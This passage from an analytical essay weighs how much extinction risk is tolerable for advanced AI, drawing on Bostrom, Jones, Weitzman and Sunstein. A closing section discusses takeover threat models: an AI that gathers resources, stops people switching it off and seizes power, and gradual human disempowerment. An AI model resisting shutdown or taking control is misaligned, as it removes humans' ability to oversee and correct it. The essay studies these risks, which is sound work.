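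The formula makes haste look better than it should because it treats an average of 40 remaining years as a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Most deaths come in old age, so the current rate is lower. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. At that rate, the tolerable risk falls from 19% to about 6% with 10% yearly safety progress, and from 3.4% to about 1% with 50% progress. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the correction matters most for delays of a few years, which Bostrom's models usually favour.

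Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one of his scenarios, the work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. With a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 10% at launch. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation leaves out what developers might learn during the pause about how dangerous the system is.

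A pause could also backfire. Bostrom mentions, among other possibilities, that development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, that computing power could accumulate and make progress explosive once the pause ended, and that a short ban could become permanent. A commenter objected that most of these are cases in which the pause fails, and that racing ahead could still be more dangerous. The objection seems right if people ignore the ban, but not if the ban gives more reckless developers the lead.

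### When the reward is wealth

People also expect benefits from AI other than longer life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when a society should continue with an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In one version, a planner decides how long to run the AI while it carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become. When γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before.

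The planner should stop once another year of growth is worth less than the lives it puts at risk. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner should then stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. If a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, the planner should continue for now, but the ratio will rise as people get richer, because extra consumption will matter less to them relative to staying alive. The last column below covers a different choice, a single gamble for unlimited wealth, and assumes that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level.

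| γ | Years of use before stopping | Consumption by then | Total extinction risk taken | Highest one-time risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% | 8% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the total risk the planner takes by a factor of more than seven. Nobody has observed how people live with 55 times today's average consumption, so we have little evidence about the value of γ at that level. Jones uses 2 in his later work on spending.

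Larger risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers the death rate, a finding Jones calls surprising. Extra wealth matters less as people get richer, whereas an extra year of life can be worth as much as an earlier one. If a safe AI doubled everyone's remaining life from 40 to 80 years and did not change consumption, the break-even risk would be 50% for any value of γ. The case for tolerating a large risk therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

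Houlden (2024) summarized *The AI Dilemma* and extended it to include the possibility of pausing to make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that searched for the best pause. The corrected results favored pausing in some cases where the original results had not.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for the sake of faster growth once AI makes the main economic decisions. With realistic risk aversion, the planner may prefer to give up the technology altogether if nobody can reduce the risk to zero. They find that only unbounded utility, which means that well-being has no ceiling as people get richer, can overturn this, as in the row for γ = 1.

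A simple calculation suggests why a ceiling on well-being makes such a difference. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would make people about seven times richer in a century. With γ = 2, that alone would provide about 86% of all the well-being that wealth could add. For people that rich, unlimited wealth would justify a one-time risk of only about 2%, compared with 14% for people at today's level of consumption. A planner who cares about the long run would therefore gain little by hurrying. Growiec and Prettner study growth, though, and their result does not settle whether much longer lives would justify the risk.

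### Paying to make the risk smaller

Even a risk worth taking can be worth spending a lot of money to reduce. In his paper on spending, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much Americans should pay to make it safer. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Jones's baseline is a 1% chance of extinction, realised after ten years, and he assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk. After ten years and some discounting, the average American's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 1.2 years of consumption, and halving that risk is worth 0.6 years. After accounting for how effectively spending reduces the risk, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of national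 output every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the best level is 8.3%. Across many combinations of assumptions, the best level averages above 8%, and spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations.

Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on existential risk without counting future generations. For example, a government that cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 340,000 American lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. Foreign lives would add to the total, but the spending could pass a cost-benefit test without them.

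The same rules can approve a large risk. By Jones's figures, an American would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Suppose AI raised American output per head by a fifth, or $17,000 a year, for 40 years. Without discounting, the total gain of $680,000 would offset a risk of nearly 7%. The true break-even risk would be lower because people want more money per percentage point as the risk grows.

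HSE already combines these two ideas in its middle band. If its test of gross disproportion were applied to AI, a company could not use the huge benefits to justify a 5% risk while refusing to pay for measures that would halve that risk.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average can hide large differences between people. Suppose AI adds 20 years to every life. The break-even risk is 1 − 10/30, or 67%, for an old person with ten years left, and 1 − 70/90, or 22%, for a child with 70 years left. If AI instead adds 1,400 years, the break-even risks rise to 99% and 95%, so the conflict between old and young almost disappears, but only if the very long lives are certain.

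Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, would therefore favour moving faster. Someone could object that the old have already had their share of life and that extra years after about 70 matter much less, so the launch should come later because the young have the most to lose. Bostrom thinks this intuition confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which the new medicine is supposed to remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

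Unequal access is a harder problem for the argument. If a safe launch gave 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and nothing to the rest, the average would again be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. Nine people in ten would then face a 77% risk of death for no benefit, yet the average is the same as if everyone had a one in ten chance of the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires got the longer lives, as one commenter imagined, the average would rise by about four hours and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000. Bostrom says that broader questions about who would profit from AI are outside the scope of his paper.

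Another commenter attacked the method. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can mean either the chance that everyone dies or the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The arithmetic would then also support a plan to kill 97% of people at random so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. If people care even a little about later generations, a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than this plan, which is sure to leave survivors.

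Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology progress, and that the lottery would leave some people far better off than others. Both distinctions are reasonable, but they depend on considerations his simplest model leaves out, so they confirm that a gain in life expectancy does not by itself make a risk tolerable.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, since a heart patient risks only their own life. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that people can analyse the trade-offs whoever makes the choice, just as a patient can. He also expects the decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate,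 so he thinks it useful to know which way to push them. Bostrom's replies are reasons to do the calculation, but they don't give a company the right to act on the result.

### Children, descendants and other routes to a longer life

Häggström also objects that the models measure people's well-being and mostly ignore what they want. He guesses that an average person would find it outrageous to be asked to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom's later models allow for this with a standard estimate of how quickly extra years lose their value. This lowers the break-even risk of death for trading 40 more years of life for a chance at 1,400 only from 97% to about 93%, so it does little to explain the reaction Häggström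 expects.

A better explanation is that people care about more than their own lives. Bostrom argues that such concerns roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. His argument works only for relatives who are already alive. An earlier launch offers people now alive no benefit that offsets a wish to have grandchildren or a wish for humanity to continue.

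Even a mild wish to help future generations changes the results of Bostrom's model. One commenter recoded it, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

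Commenters disagreed about whether people have such a wish. One cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another pointed out that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. Neither fact shows how much of their own lives people would give up, though the example suggests that 10% would be enough to matter.

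The argument also seems to prove too much, since a commenter noted that it would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a remote chance of immortality. For people with 40 years left, a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years would have been enough to justify the gamble, even if failure killed everyone. Had any earlier generation taken it, we would almost certainly not exist. Defenders of the person-affecting view have to say that this would not have been a loss to anyone, which many people will find harder to accept than the original argument.

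Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom models a sharp fall in death rates before launch. In the scenario described earlier, with the starting risk changed to 50%, this fall lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, but he never estimates how likely it is. If ordinary research had a 10% chance of giving people now alive 1,400 years, the break-even risk for launching immediately would drop from 97% to 87%. With a 50% chance, it would drop to 49%.

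Some commenters proposed freezing people at death in the hope that later doctors could revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that the technique already preserves people well enough, but he notes that hardly anyone signs up. He considers a medical breakthrough more plausible if advanced AI is still several decades away. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching advanced AI, because fewer people would die during the wait than die in ten years at present rates. If humanity also became safe from other disasters, he says, the interests of people now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

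## Irreversible loss and the value of waiting

Bostrom's models favour a delay when safety work makes the launch less dangerous. A delay can also be worthwhile if it doesn't reduce the danger but lets people find out how large it is. After an irreversible catastrophe, it is too late to use that knowledge. Some economists therefore argue that an unrecoverable loss calls for a stricter limit than its expected size suggests.

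### Keeping the choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wild area that its owner could develop now or later. Development cannot be undone, and nobody yet knows how much people will come to value the wilderness. If the owner will know more later, leaving the land alone for now has an extra value not counted in today's expected costs and benefits. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

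In the same year, Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 100 in each of two periods. There is a probability p that it is dangerous, in which case using it even once causes an irreversible loss of 15,000. An ordinary test compares using it with never using it:

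200 − 15,000p > 0, so p < 200/15,000 ≈ 1.33%.

Now suppose that waiting one period reveals whether the technology is dangerous. Society gives up the first 100. With probability 1 − p it then learns that the technology is safe and collects 100 in the second period. Otherwise it leaves the technology alone and gets nothing. Waiting is worth 100(1 − p), so going ahead at once is better only if

200 − 15,000p > 100(1 − p)

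100 > 14,900p

p < 0.67%.

At a risk of 1%, going ahead at once has an expected value of 50 and passes the ordinary test, but waiting is worth 99. The limit is stricter because the ordinary test leaves out this better option. The loss is still 15,000, which already accounts for its permanence, so a further penalty for irreversibility would count the same harm twice.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the same rule for business investment, under which a firm goes ahead only when the loss from deferring exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring loses 100. If the technology is dangerous, having the information rather than going ahead regardless saves 15,000 but forgoes 100, so the information is worth 14,900p.

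If society learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble one period later with half the benefit. Starting late is worth 100 − 15,000p, which is always 100 less than starting now, so waiting is never worthwhile and the limit returns to 1.33%.

Real tests fall between these cases. Suppose the tests would detect a real danger with probability d and never raise a false alarm. Going ahead at once is then better than waiting if p is below 0.67%/d. This limit is about 0.75% if the tests detect 90% of dangers. If they detect half, it is 1.34%, which is slightly above the ordinary limit, so the tests make no difference.

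In the two-period example, waiting looks like a large sacrifice because it gives up half of the technology's total benefit. The table shows what happens if the technology lasts longer and one period of waiting still reveals any danger.

| Periods of benefit | Limit under the ordinary test | Limit if waiting one period reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33% | 0.67% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.71% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.99% |
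| 100 | 67% | 1.96% |

The ordinary limit on risk rises with the total benefits the technology will ever bring. A limit that accounts for the option to wait depends mostly on the benefits lost during one period of delay, so large long-term benefits do much less to justify a risk that people could investigate first.

The same reasoning lowers the limit in Bostrom's simplest model, in which launching a superintelligence at once raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the system was deadly, and 0.76% of people died during that year, as they do now. If the system were safe, waiting would shorten the average person's life by about 9.6 years. If it were deadly, waiting would save 40 years. Launching at once is better only if 9.6(1 − x) > 40x, where x is the risk that the system is deadly, so the limit drops to about 19%. If testing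 would catch a deadly system only half the time, the limit is about 32%. These limits are still high because the model counts only the life expectancy of people now alive.

### When waiting is worth less

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land, which he calls independent learning. That assumption suited the collider dispute fairly well, because physicists could study strangelets and supernovae without switching the machine on. It is less suited to technologies that people learn about mainly by using them. For these, a small trial that can't itself cause the catastrophe may teach more than a delay.

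Delay can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of people the technology would have saved. Suppose the technology is a vaccine in an epidemic, with a benefit of 900 in the first period and 100 in the second. The ordinary limit is 6.7%, and the option to wait lowers it only to 6.0%. The premium shrinks as more of the benefit depends on acting at once.

Regulators may be unable to tell whether waiting is better than acting. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), notes that officials should in principle calculate the costs and benefits of delay, but usually can't because of the same lack of information that makes delay attractive.

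The result is also weaker when the choice is how much to do instead of whether to do it. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later. Such people may prefer to take the benefits early even though they could learn by waiting.

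Repeated waiting need not turn into a permanent ban. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a technology is deadly, and each year's research has a 50% chance of exposing the danger if it is real. After four years without bad news, their estimate falls below 1%. If the research had only a 10% chance of exposing the danger each year, the same reduction would take 23 years, and many people would reasonably object to waiting that long.

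### The dismal theorem

Calculating quasi-option value requires a probability of disaster. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that not knowing the probability of an unprecedented disaster is itself a reason for caution. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that extra consumption matters more to poorer people. With the same γ of 2 that Jones uses, an extra dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone living on a hundredth of today's consumption as to someone living at today's level.

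Next, suppose that future economic growth follows a bell curve. If we knew the curve's width, ruinous outcomes would be so rare that they would hardly affect the average. But we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than our estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a curve with "fat tails", on which the probability of an extreme outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of a dollar set aside for the future is infinite.

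Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He set a floor on consumption at the level where a society dies, and tied it to a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to a whole civilisation. If avoiding that death is worth 100 times a person's consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times, about 0.1%. The theorem shows that for any finite amount of data, the value of a future dollar grows without limit as this parameter rises.

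If we call the parameter λ and set γ = 2, Weitzman's assumptions imply that a society should give up as much as pλ/(1 + pλ) of its consumption to remove a probability p of catastrophe. In his example, λ is 1,000 and p is 0.5%, so the society should give up as much as 83% or so of its consumption. With λ at 100 and the same p, the share falls to 33%. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of at most 1/(1 + λ), which gives a tolerability limit of about 1% if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000.

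Ordinary estimates of the value of a life suggest a λ of about 100. Weitzman thought the figure for a civilisation should be much higher, but he did not know how much higher. He concluded that the direction of the advice was clear even though its size was uncertain. His list of comparable dangers included asteroids, strangelets and runaway computer systems. He thought the probability of an asteroid strike was almost known from the long record of orbits and collisions, whereas nobody had experience of releasing so much greenhouse gas so quickly. On this reasoning, an unprecedented activity needs a larger safety margin than a familiar one with the same estimated risk.

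Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and people's preferences. He agreed that extreme events need careful analysis, but found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to assume that an extra dollar has a finite value even to a starving person. This removes the infinity, and depending on the limit placed on that value, a probability distribution with thin tails can justify more spending than one with fat tails.

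Weitzman anticipated that move, arguing that a ceiling only replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows how to choose. His argument is a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that ignores extreme outcomes, but it doesn't offer an alternative method.

The theorem also fits extinction less well than it first appears to. The infinite value comes from worlds in which people barely survive and would value a saved dollar extremely highly. A dollar saved for a world without people is worth nothing. For extinction itself, the relevant result is the formula with λ, which always gives a finite value.

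Weitzman's model leaves out waiting and learning, and he acknowledged that including them could strengthen the case for either acting early on climate change or holding off. Greenhouse gases accumulate irreversibly, but money spent on clean energy also can't be recovered if the spending proves unnecessary. Warming is slow enough to allow some learning, but the climate takes centuries to respond fully, so people may commit themselves to a disaster before they learn about it.

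### Planning for the worst case

Sunstein built both kinds of argument into legal principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In the worked example, at a risk of 1%, the chance to wait and learn is worth 99 − 50 = 49 more than going ahead at once, so society should pay up to 49 for that chance.

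His other principle covers catastrophes and recommends precautions against the worst case. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all. The first two grounds correct for predictable mistakes and would not tighten a limit that someone had already calculated properly.

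The third ground raises the question of how to decide without probabilities, a situation called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. One answer is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of going ahead at once is 200 − 15,000 = −14,800, and the worst outcome of waiting is zero. Maximin therefore rules out going ahead at once, however small the risk, which amounts to a risk limit of zero.

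The philosopher John Rawls thought that maximin made sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise people could use an imaginary disaster to argue against any action.

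Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that in real disputes people usually care a great deal about what they would give up to avoid a catastrophe. If avoiding it means giving up almost nothing, the rule is trivial, because everyone would avoid it anyway. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He adds that earlier writers' examples of good cases for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

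Sunstein defends maximin against the common complaint that it assumes infinite risk aversion. That complaint relies on a case where the disaster is known to be very unlikely, whereas maximin is meant for cases where nobody knows how likely the disaster is. He thinks such complete ignorance is rare but does happen.

Before applying maximin, he asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. In his example, a technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, but a sensible one might not mind the possible loss. Almost everyone would agree that extinction is much worse than the other bad outcomes, so the dispute is about what people would lose by avoiding it.

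Maximin can also fail to give an answer. Someone who thinks advanced AI could prevent a fatal pandemic or a nuclear war might believe that both building it and not building it could end in extinction. The worst cases are then equally bad, and the choice has to depend on how likely each one is.

### Aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities

Some people would demand a stricter limit even if they knew the probability exactly, because they weight bad outcomes by more than their probability. Mogensen describes such a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks people can reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half.

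One simple way to apply her figure is to raise the probability of the better outcome to the power 2.585, which turns a probability of one half into a weight of one sixth. The technology in the worked example is then worth using, compared with never using it, only if

(1 − p)^2.585 > 14,800/15,000, so p < 0.52%.

If people can also wait and learn, the limit falls to 0.26%. Other functions would fit Buchak's figure but give different limits, because her figure describes an even gamble and provides little information about rare disasters.

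Buchak also argues that when we don't know how the people affected by a decision feel about risk, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. This rule seems to suit extinction, since most of the people who would die never agreed to the risk. Mogensen objects that the reasoning doesn't extend from individuals to groups. He constructs a lottery for two people in which each would reasonably prefer option B for themselves, although option A is certain to produce more total well-being. A cautious attitude can therefore lead to different choices depending on whether we apply it to each person or to the total.

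His objection has less force when everyone now alive would live or die together, because the two methods then agree. It matters more for future generations, whose numbers depend on the choice. Pettigrew showed that, in their case, strong caution can even favour extinction.

Aversion to unknown probabilities is a separate attitude. Sunstein imagines an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green. Drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000, but the number of each is unknown. Many people would rather draw from an urn known to hold 125 of each, although they have no reason to think the first urn is worse. A regulator with the same attitude would give extra weight to the pessimistic end of a range of estimates.

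Suppose experts put the risk in the worked example between 0.1% and 1%. The midpoint, 0.55%, is below the 0.67% limit, so the technology would pass. A regulator who gave the upper figure three times the weight of the lower one would use 0.775%, and the technology would fail. Weitzman suggested that this extra caution might be unnecessary for catastrophes, because uncertainty about the shape of the risk distribution already raises the expected loss. Anyone who makes both adjustments should check that they aren't counting the same uncertainty twice.

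| Ground for the limit | Highest risk for going ahead at once in the worked example | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss alone | 1.33% | The size of the loss |
| Waiting reveals the danger | 0.67% | How much waiting reveals, and what it costs |
| Risk aversion, using Buchak's figure | 0.52% | A weighting of bad outcomes |
| Risk aversion and waiting | 0.26% | Both |
| Unknown probabilities | 0.67%, tested against a pessimistic estimate | A weighting of the experts' range |
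| Dismal theorem | Lower, by an unknown amount | The value of a civilisation and the shape of the tail |
| Maximin | 0 | A believable worst case |

In this example, none of the premiums for waiting or aversion tightens the limit by more than about a factor of five, so they can't explain why some published limits are billions of times stricter than others. That difference depends mostly on how large a loss each limit assumes.

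### Correcting the limit later

Regulators could also choose the wrong premium. If they set too loose a limit on extinction risk, they may never get the chance to tighten it, whereas a later government can relax a limit that is too strict. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favours starting with the stricter limit whenever people expect to learn more, because it keeps the choice of limit open.

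This argument assumes that the strict limit is reversible, which Bostrom's warnings about bans call into doubt. People who died during the delay would not benefit when the government relaxed the limit. The argument also assumes that somebody does the research. In the worked example, a regulator who refuses permission for one period and pays for no tests gives up 100 and learns nothing.

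## Permanent loss of human control without mass deaths

Every limit in the worked example above followed from one figure, a loss of 15,000. Analysts can begin to estimate such a figure for extinction by counting the people who would die. A permanent loss of human control might kill nobody, so a tolerability criterion for it needs another measure of loss.

### Sudden takeover and slow transfer

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs, weaken societies until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

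The usual examples of a decisive event end in extinction. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI built to make paperclips kills people because they might switch it off and because it could use their bodies as material. An AI with almost any goal would have some reason to gather resources and stop people switching it off, and so to take power from them. But it would have reason to kill them only if they remained a threat or were worth more to it as raw material. An AI that had disarmed everyone might let them live, since feeding eight billion people would take a tiny part of what its advanced economy could produce.

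A commenter in the forum discussion *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai* thinks this kind of reasoning proves too much, because large countries have goals that differ from everyone else's and yet don't try to take over the world. But countries hold back partly because others could stop them, and an AI far more capable than its opponents might not face that obstacle.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route in which no AI has to seize control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers have received around 60% of output for over a century. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that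 kept their staff would lose out to companies that did not. Wages would disappear, and so would most people's spending power.

Governments similarly depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by automated systems. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

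Repairing one of these systems can weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich and may become richer, while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. The relative case might never cause a death, so a limit on deaths might never apply to it. The absolute case could plausibly end in extinction, so the limit would eventually apply, but too late to be useful.

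### Objections to the slow route

If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are people. The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* therefore predicts that power will end up in a few human hands. Its guess is that, if developers can build AI that does what they intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *gradual disempowerment* takes a similar view.

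Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay with a partial answer, that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. Ownership also lasts only as long as a state enforces it. But even if the critics are right, the regulator still has a problem, because a criterion that required only that some human remain in charge would allow a permanent dictatorship by a few dozen people, in which almost everyone had lost control.

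Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, asks when humans were ever in control. It also calls collusion between AI systems in China and America unlikely, and notes that the rest of society could already gang up on any one person but hardly ever does. The point about collusion is stronger against a coordinated takeover than against a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments each follow their own incentives. The point about control is harder to answer. Similarly, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on how well institutions serve people today. If they serve most people badly, those people have less to lose.

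People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major changes usually provoke. He adds that the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing it will fail. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* predicts that a slow loss of control would give people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI.

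Kulveit and colleagues reply that coordination would be hard because the companies that gain from replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. This seems to explain why resistance might fail better than why it wouldn't happen. If people did resist, the transfer of power might not be peaceful, and ordinary limits on deaths would then apply again.

### Dating the loss

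A yearly probability requires an event that can be dated, such as a sudden takeover. A gradual loss of control has no such date, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as lacking "a single defining event".

Suppose workers' share of output starts at 60% and falls by two percentage points a year. Someone who thinks people lose control when the share reaches 30% would date the catastrophe to year 15, and someone who chooses 10% would date it to year 25. If everyone knew the decline was coming, the yearly risk would be zero in every year except the one chosen. The real point of no return might come before both dates, for example when the army no longer needed human recruits.

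Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis does include an event that can be dated, the final shock, but a yearly probability can still mislead. Suppose a serious shock comes once every 20 years on average, and that a healthy society fails to recover from one shock in 1,000 and a weakened society from one in ten. Weakening the society then raises the yearly risk of permanent collapse from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200, although shocks are no more frequent. If 1,000 companies contributed equally to the weakening, each would add only about 5 in a million to the yearly risk. Every company could stay within a limit of 1 in 100,000 while their combined effect was about 500 times that limit. Kasirzadeh says that judging where the critical threshold lies would draw on expert opinion, past trends and continuous monitoring, but she leaves that work to others.

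One way to avoid having to say when the loss of control happened is to limit the chance that, by a fixed year such as 2100, people will no longer be able to regain control. This still requires a test of whether they could regain control, and nobody could be certain of the result at the time.

It would take a very long time to learn whether an AI's rule was permanent. Suppose an AI takes power, and its rule seems equally likely to be permanent or to have a 2% chance of ending each year. After 50 years of uninterrupted rule, the chance that it is permanent would have risen from 50% to 73%, and it would take about 200 years to reach 98%. Unlike extinction, this catastrophe would leave people alive to learn from it, but they would learn too late to correct the limit. Greaves's expected-value definition avoids the wait because analysts can judge a takeover by how likely it is to last.

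### Treating it as equal to extinction

Writers on existential risk usually put permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction, as does *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook. On its scale, a risk that affects roughly 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery is only "catastrophic".

If extinction and disempowerment are equally bad, one limit applies to their combined probability. Under Russell's looser limit of 1 in 100 million a year, an AI system with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a billion and a yearly disempowerment risk of 1 in a million would pass if only extinction counted. With equal weights, its combined risk would be about 100 times the limit.

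If the same limit applies to AI takeovers with and without mass deaths, the regulator doesn't have to guess how likely a takeover is to leave people alive. That is a practical advantage, because a developer who can't rule out a takeover probably can't predict what the AI would do afterwards either.

However, some extinction limits have no basis when nobody dies. Kent derived his limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year from a tolerable number of deaths, and a bloodless takeover kills no one. To apply his figure to disempowerment, we have to assume that losing control is as bad as dying, which is the point in dispute. Someone with a person-affecting view could reject that assumption, because people now alive might live out comfortable lives under AI rule.

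People who count future generations also have to decide whether losing control is a catastrophe if everyone still lives well. Kulveit and colleagues say that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. On that view, it would be a catastrophe. It might not be if what matters is how well people live, since Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth could all be good ones under a benevolent machine government.

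The answer changes again if we include space. On Bostrom's figure of 10³² biological lives beyond Earth, a humanity confined to Earth would lose all but one part in 10¹⁶ of its future. But the AI might fill the rest of space itself. Greaves's definition allows for intelligent, sentient successors, and she adds that even takeover by a non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if it created large numbers of beings with good lives. So an impartial judge might consider the same takeover nearly harmless or as bad as extinction, depending on whether machines can have experiences, and regulators have no agreed way to test that.

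Grey and Segerie separately discuss "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In these futures people are safe and well off but lose their purpose because AI does every meaningful activity better than they can. Someone who treats disempowerment as equal to extinction has to say whether it is so bad because people lose good lives, purpose or control. Only the loss of control would justify the same judgement of every permanent takeover.

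### Giving it a fraction of the weight

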